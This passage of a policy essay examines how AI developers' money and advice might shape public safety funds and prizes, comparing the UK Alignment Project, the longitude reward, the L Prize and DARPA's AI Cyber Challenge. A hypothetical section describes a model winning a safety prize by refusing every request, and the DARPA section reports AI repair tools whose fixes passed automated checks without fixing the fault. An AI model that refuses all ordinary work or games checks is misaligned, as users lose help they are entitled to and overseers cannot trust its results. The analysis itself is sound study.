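The evidence on research agendas is more relevant, because a developer doesn't need to change any result if the fund never pays for the research most likely to embarrass it. The developers' own research gives some idea of what they would prefer. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. They found that corporate research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing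 models before release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, had declined.

The Alignment Project's priorities resemble the alignment half of that agenda, so developers may have seen no need to change them. The resemblance may not reflect industry influence, though, since a government worried about losing control of AI systems would fund alignment research whatever the companies wanted. The comparison is also limited because Strauss and colleagues studied research by companies' own staff, not research that companies paid outsiders to do.

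The projects the institute highlighted are mostly theoretical. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make AI training more predictable. OpenAI says it wants independent researchers to explore ideas that may not fit "any one organization's roadmap". These projects seem to match that description, and they are also unlikely to expose a fault in a product OpenAI sells today.

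### A British fund without developers' money

By comparison, the award announcement for the institute's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, lists no frontier developer as a funder. The scheme supported research on the risks of using AI in hospitals, financial markets and other important services. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes how the institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications.

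| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Largest usual grant | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Who made the shortlist | More than 150 outside reviewers | The institute's research sponsors |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Who assessed the shortlist | Outside expert panel | Expert panel without the sponsors |
| Who made the final choice | The institute | Selection board, with possible scoring by funders |
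| Funded | 20 | 60 |

Two parts of UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder, led the review of the systemic grants. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the expert panel. Industry therefore had a role in the review, but not as a funder with its own scoring rules.

The institute also had discretion over the systemic grants. It chose the final 20 after the panel had finished, and it is unclear from the announcement whether it followed the panel's order. Outsiders made the first cut for those grants, whereas in the Alignment Project officials made the first cut and the co-funders could express their preferences near the end.

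The winning projects in the systemic scheme dealt more directly with everyday harms. One team planned to develop AI risk training for union members, another studied disinformation during security incidents, and a third looked at how to investigate AI failures and learn from them. Strauss and colleagues found that companies were neglecting these kinds of problems, which arise after release. The difference probably reflects the two schemes' stated aims more than their reviewers or funders.

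A developer's donation can shift the balance between such schemes even if nobody interferes with how either scores applications. Twenty systemic grants of up to £200,000 total at most £4 million, compared with £27 million for the Alignment Project. When a developer adds £5.6 million to an alignment fund, alignment takes up a larger share of publicly run safety research. Donors are entitled to choose their causes, but a government that wanted to keep the balance could put more of its own money into subjects that developers don't support.

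### Free computing

Unlike cash, which a grantee can spend on a researcher's salary or with any supplier, AWS computing credits can be used only on AWS. The credits may cost Amazon much less than their face value, especially if it has spare machines, and researchers who use them learn Amazon's systems.

These credits give a cloud company little control over the research, because a team can use them to test a model made by Amazon, a competitor or a university. The institute also had computing from other providers, and applicants who needed dedicated hardware for security reasons could ask for it.

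Credits for a developer's own models can restrict the research more. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists API credits among the possible benefits. An API lets researchers send requests to a company's model and receive its answers, usually without seeing the calculations inside. That may be enough for studying how a model behaves, but a team that wants to find out whether the model is hiding something would need deeper access, which credits do not provide. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US prize, similarly depended on donated models.

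A developer can also run a credit scheme without a government partner. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its Tinker service, to work on models whose weights anyone can download. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests research directions, such as training models to get better at defending computers than at attacking them, though the company welcomes other ideas. The Alignment Project, by contrast, at least puts a public body between the donor and the researcher.

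### The case for taking the money

The best argument for developers' contributions is that the research would otherwise lack money. The institute had about 100 promising proposals and could fund only 60, even after OpenAI and Microsoft joined. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, it would probably have funded about a dozen fewer. Applicants also had to explain why they needed the fund's help, which probably excluded some work that would have gone ahead anyway.

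Pooling the money protects independence better than the likely alternative, in which each developer picks its own researchers and negotiates with them directly. Researchers in a pooled fund deal mainly with the institute, and a project that one company dislikes can still win support from another funder. Irving's argument that company research is narrow also supports the fund. If developers explore only some of the possible approaches, outsiders need money to try the rest, and it makes little sense to refuse it from the companies with the most to spare.

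The British government could have provided £5.6 million itself, but it had not done so by the time Irving appealed for donors, and the researchers waiting for a decision needed the money. The argument for accepting the companies' contribution would be weaker if the government had cut its own funding when they joined, but nothing published suggests that it did.

No public evidence shows that a developer has distorted the Alignment Project. Nobody has identified a proposal that was rejected because a funder disliked it, a paper that a funder suppressed, or a finding that was changed to suit a funder. The fund therefore does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. It is too early to judge the research, since many projects were due to run for up to two years from early 2026.

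UK AISI could resolve much of the remaining doubt by publishing which funder paid for each project, any scores that funders gave, and how closely the awards followed the panel's ranking. It could do this without naming unsuccessful applicants. If the developers' projects were next on the panel's list, that would be good evidence for OpenAI's assurance.

A second round would have been a harder test of the arrangement, because OpenAI and Microsoft would have been partners while the institute was still writing the priorities and choosing the shortlist. In February 2026 the government promised to open one that summer. According to the fund's website, UK AISI is now "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason. Some researchers from the institute's alignment team are helping to start Resolution, a large non-profit for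 alignment research, so the institute may have had fewer people to run another round.

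## The longitude reward and the L Prize: who wrote the test

The Alignment Project chooses its researchers before they start work. A prize is open to anyone who can pass its test, so a company that wants to affect the result has to influence the people who write the test or those who apply it. Which group matters more depends on how much the test specifies. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a reward for finding a ship's longitude and left a board of commissioners to judge whether a method was practical. In 2007 the US Congress offered $10 million for an efficient light bulb and specified its brightness, power, colour and size.

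### Longitude to within half a degree

Longitude is a position east or west. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so every four minutes of difference between local time and the time at home is one degree of longitude. Sailors could work out their longitude if they knew the time at home, but no clock in 1714 kept good enough time on a rolling ship.

Parliament offered £10,000 for a method of finding longitude to within 60 nautical miles (one degree), £15,000 for 40 nautical miles and £20,000 for 30. The blog Adam Smith, Esq. (2013) quotes the test, a voyage from Great Britain to a port in the West Indies that the commissioners would choose. To win the top reward on a six-week voyage, a clock could gain or lose no more than two minutes in total, or about three seconds a day.

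The Act also required a method to be "practicable and useful at sea" (quoted in Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*). Parliament did not say how often a method had to succeed, how much it could cost, or whether a single working instrument counted as a method. It left those questions to 24 commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude. They included politicians, senior naval officers, the Astronomer Royal and professors of mathematics and astronomy.

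### Harrison's watch and the rules of 1765

John Harrison, a carpenter turned clockmaker, worked on the problem for decades, with money from the Board. In 1761 his son William took Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch now known as H4, on a voyage to Jamaica. By the Harrisons' reckoning it was off by about five seconds. The Board refused to pay the full reward because nobody had agreed beforehand how much the watch normally gained or lost each day, and because Jamaica's own longitude was uncertain. The Board insisted on another trial, to Barbados in 1764, and this time the error was about 39 seconds, or 10 nautical miles, a third of what the top reward allowed.

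The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne had sailed to Barbados to establish the island's longitude for the trial. While there, he also tested the main alternative to a clock, the lunar-distance method, in which a navigator measures the angle between the Moon and a star and looks up the corresponding time in tables. Maskelyne had already published a guide to the method and was one of its leading supporters. In February 1765 he became Astronomer Royal, which gave him a seat on the Board that was judging the clock.

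Parliament changed the terms the same year. Harrison would receive half of the £20,000 once he had explained under oath how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers. He would get the rest only after other watches of the same design had passed their own trials. The 1714 Act contained neither condition. The new act also rewarded the widow of Tobias Mayer, the German astronomer whose tables had made the lunar method workable.

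Harrison explained his watch and received the first half of the reward. The Board then had Maskelyne test H4 at Greenwich, and he concluded that it could not reliably stay within one degree of longitude over a six-week voyage. Harrison accused him of bias. Nearly 80, Harrison appealed to George III, whose private observatory tested his next watch. He then petitioned Parliament, which voted him £8,750 in 1773. His payments over 36 years came to £23,065, more than the top reward, though the Board never declared him the winner.

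Parliament rewrote the test again as soon as Harrison had his money. According to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks, the Longitude Act of 1774 repealed the earlier acts and halved the rewards. It also set out in great detail the trials a timekeeper had to pass, so later clockmakers knew much better what they had to do.

### Did the Board treat Harrison fairly?

Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995) made Maskelyne the villain. Several historians think this is unfair to him and to the Board. Richard Dunn and Rebekah Higgitt, in *Finding Longitude* (2014), point to the Board's long financial support for Harrison and treat clocks and lunar distances as complementary methods, which is how navigators came to use them. Jim Bennett, in an essay on Harrison's trials, stresses that Harrison and the commissioners disagreed about what Parliament had offered to buy. Harrison thought he had to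 produce a watch that kept accurate time on a voyage to the West Indies, but the commissioners thought the public was paying for a method that others could learn and repeat.

The commissioners had a good point, because a watch that only Harrison could build would have helped only one ship. They later paid another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, to copy H4. He took more than two years and charged about £500, but the copy performed very well on James Cook's second voyage. Kendall's success settled the Board's question in Harrison's favour, though nobody could have known in 1765 that it would.

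The timing is harder to defend, because disclosure and successful copies became conditions of the main reward only in 1765, after Harrison's watch had met the published standard of accuracy. Parliament had offered him £5,000 in 1763 to reveal how the watch worked, but he and the commissioners could not agree on what he had to disclose, and the Barbados trial went ahead before he had explained it.

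Maskelyne had no claim to the reward, and his doubts may have been sincere, but he stood to gain professional reputation. Current US prize law bars judges with a personal or financial interest in an entrant, but a rule like that might not have excluded him, because he did not stand to gain money. A scientist from an AI developer could be in much the same position if, as a judge of a safety prize, they had to choose between the developer's favourite technique and an outsider's.

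### Ten conditions for a light bulb

The US energy law of December 2007 created the Bright Tomorrow Lighting Prizes, or L Prize. The largest was for a replacement for the 60-watt bulb, of which Americans bought about 425 million a year, according to *Philips awarded first 'L Prize' for 60W replacement* (2011). Entries had to use solid-state lighting, which in practice meant light-emitting diodes (LEDs).

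The law, as printed in Title 42 of the U.S. Code (*The Public Health and Welfare*), lists ten conditions that a lamp had to meet at the same time. Some concern its shape, screw fitting and suitability for mass production. The table compares the numerical conditions with the figures the Department of Energy (DOE) and the trade press reported for Philips's winning lamp.

| | Required by the 2007 law | Philips's lamp |
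|---|---|---|
| Light output | More than 900 lumens | 910 lumens |
| Power | No more than 10 watts | 9.7 watts |
| Efficiency | More than 90 lumens per watt | 93.4 lumens per watt |
| Colour rendering (out of 100) | More than 90 | 93 |
| Colour temperature | 2,750 to 3,000 kelvin | 2,727 kelvin |
| Light remaining after 25,000 hours | 70% | 97.1% (predicted) |

The efficiency condition was redundant, because any lamp that gives more than 900 lumens on 10 watts or less must exceed 90 lumens per watt. The brightness condition excluded some good lamps. DOE treats 800 lumens as equivalent to a 60-watt bulb, so a lamp that gave 800 lumens on 8 watts would have been a fair replacement. At 100 lumens per watt, it would also have been more efficient than the winner, but it would have failed the brightness condition.

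### Who wrote the figures

The figures were in a Senate bill by April 2007. Knowledge Ecology International's *Bright Tomorrow Lighting Prizes* reproduces the text, which names seven senators from both parties as sponsors but not the people who drafted it. Ledbetter's *L Prize* (2014), a review from the national laboratory that managed the contest's technical work, confirms that the key specifications came from the statute and that the U.S. Department of Energy added others, with help from California utilities on the 60-watt lamp. The department's 2009 brochure, *Transforming the lighting landscape*, says it wanted the utilities' experience of bringing new lighting products to market.

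Nothing in the bill, the law or DOE's accounts shows a lamp maker writing the specification. Utilities had their own interest, since many run energy-saving programmes, but they did not make lamps.

The text also changed between April and December in ways that are hard to attribute to a large manufacturer. The bill required 10,000 finished lamps, while the law required only "commercially accepted quality control lots", and DOE later settled on 2,000. The law kept the bill's provision allowing private contributions to the prizes but barred contributors from competing.

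There is no evidence that industry drafted the test, but it could still have suited a company that was already close to passing it. No product on the market was close. Ledbetter reports that typical LED lamps in 2009 gave 200 to 400 lumens at 30 to 60 lumens per watt, less than half the required brightness and at most two-thirds of the required efficiency. *In L Prize Competition, Everyone's a Winner* (Brodrick, 2012) reports that even in December 2011, none of the 135 LED lamps DOE reviewed matched the winner's combination of output, efficiency and colour. Philips may have had better lamps in its laboratories in 2007, but Congress clearly did not copy the figures from a product already on sale.

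### A race with one runner

Philips was nevertheless the only company to enter. It submitted its lamps in late 2009 and won on 3 August 2011. Jim Brodrick, who ran DOE's lighting programme, admitted in LEDs Magazine's *Philips wins L Prize for 60W-replacement LED lamps* (2011) that the department had wanted "more of a horse race". He blamed the lack of competition on the prize's demanding requirements.

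Entering was also expensive. An entrant had to supply 2,000 lamps and show that it could make more than 250,000 in the first year of production. Ledbetter estimated that Philips spent about $10 million, the same amount it won. Elizabeth Donoff, a lighting editor who had run competitions herself, asked in Architect's *The L Prize Process* whether requiring 2,000 samples had ruled out everyone except large, established manufacturers. A small firm would have had to spend the money without knowing whether it would win, or even whether the prize would be funded. Electronic Design's *10 Million Dollar Light Bulb Prize Remains Unfunded* noted in 2009 that Congress had not yet provided any cash.

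The law only required an entrant to be incorporated in the United States and have its main place of business there, but DOE's contest rules also required an American-made LED chip. Philips could make its chips in San Jose, California, while a rival that bought cheaper chips from Asia would have had to find a new supplier.

Donoff also criticised the lack of deadlines. The cash would go to the first entry that passed, and the contest could close at any time after that. Lighting Science Group announced in March 2011 that it intended to enter, and General Electric followed in July. DOE closed the category in August without testing a lamp from either company, although its rules had allowed for two runners-up. The runners-up would have shared in promotions by electricity companies.

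### What the numbers left to the judges

DOE tested the Philips lamps for 18 months. Two outside laboratories measured the light from about 200 of them. Electricity companies and other partners installed more than 1,300 in homes, offices, hospitals and shops (Brodrick 2011, *Postings*). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran 200 lamps continuously at 45°C to predict how they would age. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *L Prize 60W Entry Lab Testing*, another laboratory subjected the lamps to heat, humidity, vibration and bad power supplies until all of the ordinary fluorescent lamps alongside them had failed, but the Philips lamps kept working. A committee of experts from outside the federal government then decided whether the entry had met the requirements.

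The committee still had to judge whether the lamp met the 900-lumen requirement. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, obtained a DOE report showing that 5 of 100 lamps fell below 900 lumens at one laboratory and 62 of 100 did at the other. Philips had passed if only the average, which was 910, had to exceed 900, but had failed if every lamp did. The law requires only that the entrant produce a lamp "capable of" more than 900 lumens. DOE replied that the range, from 873 to 967, was normal for manufactured goods. The reviewers also relied on Philips's own measurements, in which all 2,000 lamps passed.

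An engineer who worked on Lighting Science Group's entry told the Free Beacon that his team had redesigned its lamp repeatedly because it treated 900 lumens as an absolute minimum. As a rival, he had reason to complain, but his complaint is fair because Philips benefited from a tolerance that its competitors did not know about.

The reviewers also relaxed the test of how evenly a lamp spreads its light. The law required a pattern "similar to" an ordinary bulb's. DOE's rules specified measuring this over angles from 0 to 150 degrees, but the reviewers accepted 0 to 135 degrees after the Philips lamp fell short near the edge.

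DOE had already loosened the colour requirement. Its 2009 brochure gives the permitted range as 2,700 to 3,000 kelvin, while the law sets the minimum at 2,750. The winning lamp's reported 2,727 kelvin was within the brochure's range but below the legal minimum. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in a living room, and DOE changed the figure before Philips submitted its lamps, probably to match a standard colour category. Although DOE had changed this number, Brodrick told LEDs Magazine that the department could not deviate from the numbers in the legislation.

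None of this amounts to capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The Free Beacon reports that Philips spent nearly $1.8 million lobbying Congress to fund the programme, though some of that probably went on other subjects. Asking Congress to pay a prize it had promised is also different from asking for an easier test. The lamp was very good. DOE kept 31 lamps from the long-term test running past 60,000 hours. None failed, and on average they still gave 95% of their original light.

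### The condition that Congress left out

The ten conditions did not include a price. DOE set price targets of $22 in the first year of sales, $15 in the second and $8 in the third, but Whitaker (2011) pointed out in *the L Prize and the LED lamp market* that these were not requirements. He also noted that DOE had tested hand-made samples, not lamps from a production line.

The lamp went on sale in 2012 at $50. Home Depot was selling another Philips LED bulb for $24.97 (Whoriskey 2012, *Government-subsidized green light bulb carries costly price tag*). Philips argued that the contest's requirements for efficiency, brightness and colour had made the lamp more expensive. It also said that electricity companies' rebates of up to $30 would bring the price down to the target (EBMag, *Philips Lighting responds to erroneous reports of L Prize bulb prices*). Whoriskey found that existing rebates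 were at most about $10.

Ledbetter concludes that the lamp was over-specified and overpriced for the market, and that the long evaluation gave competitors time to catch up. He also credits the technology with saving consumers more than $13 million in energy costs by early 2013. Philips used the technology in cheaper bulbs and claimed that the prize had moved the field forward by three to five years. But Philips had won the prize, and LED lamps were improving quickly anyway, so it is uncertain how much the prize itself contributed.

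By 2014, nobody had entered the L Prize's category for reflector lamps, and DOE had not opened the third category, for a "21st Century Lamp". Ledbetter says the obstacle was matching the statute's technical requirements to a useful product. The figures Congress set in 2007 did not suit a market that changed every few months, and only Congress could revise them.

### A vaccine commitment with a required profile

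A similar argument arose over pneumococcal vaccines, which protect children against a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment to top up the price of vaccines for poor countries, provided that the vaccines met a published profile. The profile required, among other things, protection against three particular strains, two of which the leading product of the time did not cover. Improved vaccines from GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer, both nearly finished, met this requirement. Critics such as the health policy scholar Donald Light argued that the scheme would mostly reward companies for products they had already developed. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists involved in designing such commitments, replied in a 2020 paper that the pilot had deliberately chosen a vaccine close to completion,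 because it was meant to get companies to build factories and supply poor countries sooner rather than to invent something. This is a good answer if the sponsors wanted supply, but it implies that the profile would have been a poor test for a prize meant to produce new research.

### How historical juries behaved

In *Inventing Ideas* (2020), the economic historian Zorina Khan compares prizes with patents in Britain, France and the United States over the 18th and 19th centuries. She argues that prize juries were often inconsistent and open to favouritism. In Britain, winning was more closely related to an inventor's social standing than to the value of the invention. Patents had faults too, but an inventor with a patent had to persuade customers instead of a committee. Her evidence is strongest against prizes whose judges have wide discretion, as the Board of Longitude did.

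Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas reached a more favourable conclusion in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012). They studied the competitions for farm machinery and other inventions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939. Prizes attracted many more entries, and the number of valuable patents rose in the fields where the society offered prizes. Medals had more effect than money, perhaps because farmers bought from medal winners.

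A society might offer prizes in fields that are already advancing, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were. To account for this, the researchers examined periods when the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule. The effect was clearest in those periods. Rotation also makes lobbying harder, because a manufacturer with a new plough almost ready cannot easily persuade the organisers to offer a prize for ploughs that year.

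The two findings are compatible because Khan looks mainly at who won and whether they deserved to, while Brunt and his colleagues measure how much inventing the competitions prompted. A prize can prompt new inventions even if the jury chooses badly among them. But inventors who expect favouritism have less reason to enter, so the benefit depends on them trusting the judges at least a little.

### The model that refuses everything

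Suppose a government offers $5 million for the AI model that gives the fewest harmful answers. Testers ask each model for help with 500 dangerous tasks, such as launching a cyberattack, and 500 harmless ones, such as filling in a tax form.

| Model | Harmful answers to 500 dangerous requests | Useful answers to 500 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 450 (90%) |
| C | 10 | 490 (98%) |

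Model A wins by refusing every request, which satisfies the test perfectly, although nobody would want to use the model. Because the criterion is precise, the judges cannot reject Model A, just as DOE could not give the L Prize to an excellent 800-lumen lamp.

The obvious fix is to require a minimum share of useful answers. If the minimum is 85%, B wins. If it is 95%, B is disqualified and C wins, despite giving more harmful answers. Both thresholds sound reasonable, and the choice between them is worth $5 million. C's developer only has to persuade the officials writing the rules that a model that fails one in ten ordinary customers is useless, which may well be true. It does not need to influence a judge or fake a result.

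A precise test therefore shifts influence from the judges to the people who draft the test. Once the government has published the 95% threshold, a judge who dislikes C's developer can do little to change the result, and a losing contestant can check the scores. But a conversation months earlier, before most contestants had heard of the prize, may have strongly influenced the threshold.

The government could instead offer the money for "the safest useful model". Judges could dismiss A at once and weigh six harmful answers against ten, taking into account how dangerous each answer was. They would also decide what "useful" meant after seeing the entries, which is roughly what happened to Harrison. A developer would gain little by lobbying over the wording, so it would care much more about who the judges were.

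DOE has moved in this direction with its own prize. The new version it described in 2021 offered $12.2 million for exceptional achievement in five areas, including quality of light, connectivity, and "innovation and inclusion" (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). A lamp that nobody foresaw when writing the rules could qualify under those terms, but deciding whether it is exceptionally inclusive takes much more judgement than measuring its light output.

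Precise criteria are probably the safer choice where officials can measure what they want. That is harder for AI safety than for lighting, partly because scores on some safety benchmarks largely track a model's general capability. Developers also know far better than officials how their models would score against a given threshold. C's developer could run a similar test privately, find that its model answered 98% of harmless requests, and recommend 95% as an industry norm. Officials would need results from several companies' models to see which companies that threshold favoured. Without those results, they could set the threshold before the models existed, as Congress did with the light bulb, and accept the risk of choosing the wrong one.

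## The AI Cyber Challenge: developers as partners in a public prize

Congress allowed companies to contribute to the L Prize but barred contributors from competing for it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, applied a similar rule to its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The contest concerned software security, not the alignment of AI models, so it is only an analogy for a safety prize. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were formal partners, so it is a useful case for studying developers' influence over a public prize.

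### Two years and $29.5 million

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) named the four partners at the contest's launch. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set total prizes at $29.5 million. Seven small businesses won $1 million each in March 2024 for papers describing the systems they planned to build. The top seven teams in the semifinal that August won $2 million each and a place in the final, which offered prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won prizes at all three stages, totaling $6 million.

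Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. They include members of three finalist teams and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest, and some list Microsoft as an affiliation. They therefore had unusually good data, but also some stake in how the contest looks. They report that 42 teams entered. In the final, the seven remaining systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

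Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the challenge. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. It gives the repair rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. The systems also found real, unplanted flaws. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

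### How one flaw could earn 12 points

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gave a system up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, up to 6 for a repair that removed it without breaking the software, and up to 1 for correctly judging whether a report of a flaw was genuine. Correctly linking a flaw to its repair earned another 4 points, or 7 if the system also linked a report. Systems lost points for wrong links. The value of each finding, repair and report check fell steadily to half by the deadline.

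A system that immediately found, repaired and linked a flaw earned 12 points. One that did the same at the last minute earned 6, and one that found the flaw but could not repair it earned 2 at most. DARPA (2025) described repairs as having three times the weight of discoveries. The linking bonus made the incentive to repair flaws even stronger, since repairing and linking a flaw already found could add 10 points to the original 2.

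DARPA also multiplied a team's score on each challenge by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the share of the team's counted submissions that were accurate. A team that had earned 40 points on a challenge lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were accurate, but kept 37.5 points at 50% and only 23.6 at 20%. Teams could therefore experiment a little without losing much, but they lost many more points if they submitted guesses in bulk.

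Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers based the weights on how much time each kind of submission would save software developers, or waste if it was wrong. Their breakdown of the final scores shows how much the results depended on those weights.

| Team | Finding flaws | Repairs | Checking reports | Linking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
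| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

The university team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws but lost most of its repair points because of a software bug. If only discoveries had counted, and every team had still built the system it did, 42-b3yond-6ug would have won $3 million in the final instead of nothing. Theori, a US and Korean security company, lost 16.3 points to the accuracy factor. It finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits and so won $1.5 million less.

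### Building for the score

Teams designed their systems around these rules. All seven submitted proof of a flaw as soon as they had it, because duplicate proofs did not reduce their accuracy. Three teams attempted repairs for flaws they had not yet proved. A bad repair did reduce accuracy, so they limited the number of these repairs and held them back until later in the challenge. Trail of Bits came second despite checking only one of the 13 flaw reports, which were worth little.

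The organisers also changed rules that produced the wrong incentives. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a repair only if that team had also proved the flaw, which put teams that were better at repairs at a disadvantage. In the final, DARPA dropped that condition and tested each repair against the crash-causing inputs that all the teams found. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) argued that this would reward repairs that fixed the underlying fault instead of blocking one input.

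Automatic tests could miss a bad repair. Zhang and colleagues tried two general-purpose AI repair tools on the planted flaws and had experts examine every repair that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 38% of one tool's repairs and 46% of the other's. For example, some repairs stopped a program from running forever by imposing an arbitrary limit, without fixing the cause. The best contest systems did better, but 16% to 21% of their repairs were still wrong.

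DARPA therefore added a vaguer rule to the precise scoring in its guide, which prohibited exploiting the scoring method in ways that broke the spirit of the contest. Judges of an AI safety prize would probably need the power to enforce a similar rule, which would give them some of the Board of Longitude's discretion in unusual cases.

### What the partners gave

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, and provided technical support. For the semifinal, each of the four partners had given every qualifying team $5,000 in credits. Teams could spend Google's credits on a range of its cloud services, including its Gemini models, according to Google's *Supporting competitors for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, gave expert advice to contestants and challenge designers.

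The partners had no formal power over the result. DARPA's rules barred companies with a collaboration agreement for the contest from entering it or sponsoring a team, and DARPA promised all teams equal access to the partners' resources. It kept sole discretion over changes to the scoring guide. In a dispute during the final, DARPA's leaders could decide the matter themselves or put it to a vote of the teams, but not the partners, with DARPA's programme manager breaking a tie.

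The developers did not judge the contest. Software checked the submissions, and the organisers audited the results. ExecutiveBiz reports that three government bodies evaluated the small businesses' papers: the Air Force Research Laboratory, a Pentagon research office and the health research agency ARPA-H.

Developers could still have influenced the test by giving advice. DARPA's *Request for Comments Scoring and Exemplar Preview* (2023) opened the semifinal scoring method to public comment, and DARPA revised the format after reading the responses. Trail of Bits, for instance, complained in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) that DARPA's sample problem lacked a test suite. Microsoft advised the challenge designers more privately, and DARPA's announcements do not describe what that advice covered.

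No public evidence shows that a partner changed the scoring. Anthropic and OpenAI also had little obvious reason to care whether a repair earned 6 points or 4, and more reason to care about which models the teams could use and who would pay for them.

### The benefit of having teams build on your models

About 94% of the finalists' spending on AI models in the scored round went to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Zhang and colleagues. The other 6% went to Google's Gemini and to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI was not one of the four partners, so DARPA had not limited the teams to partners' models, but it did control which models they could use. Team Atlanta explains in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that during the contest rounds, the systems could reach only approved commercial models and the resources they needed to build the software.

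A team could also run its own model, but DARPA's conditions made this less attractive. The team had to get approval at least a week before the round, show the organisers how to reproduce the model, and release its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also had to run the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. For the final, DARPA gave each team $50,000 for commercial models and a separate $85,000 for Azure. A team that ran its own model would have had to pay for it from the Azure budget, leaving some of the commercial model budget unused.

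These conditions had sensible reasons behind them. Reproducible models made cheating harder, and a common cloud service made the comparison fairer. The separate budgets probably mattered little, because no team used up either one. Two teams adapted an open model, but only one of them used it in the final. Zhang and colleagues think teams avoided open models mainly because adapting them was expensive and uncertain, and they suggest a separate category for open models in future contests.

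The partners made little or nothing from the models the teams used in the final. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the scored round at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's share would have been about $77,000, far less than the credits they had donated. Most of the other $277,000 went on computing, so Microsoft supplied the more expensive product. Microsoft's cloud was the only one the rules required, and the organisers paid for it.

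The longer-term benefit to model companies could be larger. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software but exempted the commercial products the systems relied on. Anyone who downloads a system designed around Claude or GPT may therefore have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI to run it. DARPA put the average cost of a contest task at $152. If language models accounted for the same share of that cost as they did of total spending, an organisation running 1,000 similar tasks would pay model companies about $35,000.

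However, customers would not be locked in to one company's models. Five of the seven finalists used a software library that can send requests to several companies' models, which makes switching easier. Models have also improved so much since 2025 that users may want to replace the ones the finalists used anyway.

The contest's design gave developers another benefit. One of DARPA's stated objectives was to encourage the "growth and adaptation" of AI models for security work. DARPA also recorded how the systems used the models and promised to publish data from the contest. A developer could study that data to improve its security products, but so could its competitors. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this market. Jason Clinton, its chief information security officer, said on DARPA's *Anthropic* page that the company had joined because language models would transform the search for software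 flaws.

The developers got publicity and potential customers from the contest, but this does not show that they captured it. The public got seven working systems and repairs to real software. The developers' interests largely matched the public's because the contest tested other people's software.

The same partnership would be more troublesome in a safety prize, which would test the developers' own models. DARPA's organisers could plant 63 flaws in open-source software without help from Anthropic or OpenAI, but they would need the developer's cooperation to plant hidden faults in Claude or GPT. They could instead use models whose weights anyone can download, but the winning tools might not work as well on the most advanced closed models.

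### What US prize law leaves open

DARPA ran the contest under Section 3719 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Prize competitions*, the main federal law on prizes. The law lets companies contribute to the prize money or to the cost of designing and running a contest, but forbids agencies from giving a donor "any special consideration" in return. Every two years, the White House science office must report to Congress on each contest's private funds and their sources. Agencies cannot announce a prize until they have the money or a written commitment for it, a rule that would have prevented the L Prize's long wait for funding.

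The prize law allows judges to come from private companies. They must not work for a registered participant, have a financial interest in one, or have family or financial ties to an individual contestant. But a company that donates models and does not enter the contest is not a participant. If a developer lent its model to a contest for tools that detect deception, one of its engineers could therefore judge whether a tool that detected deception by that model should win.

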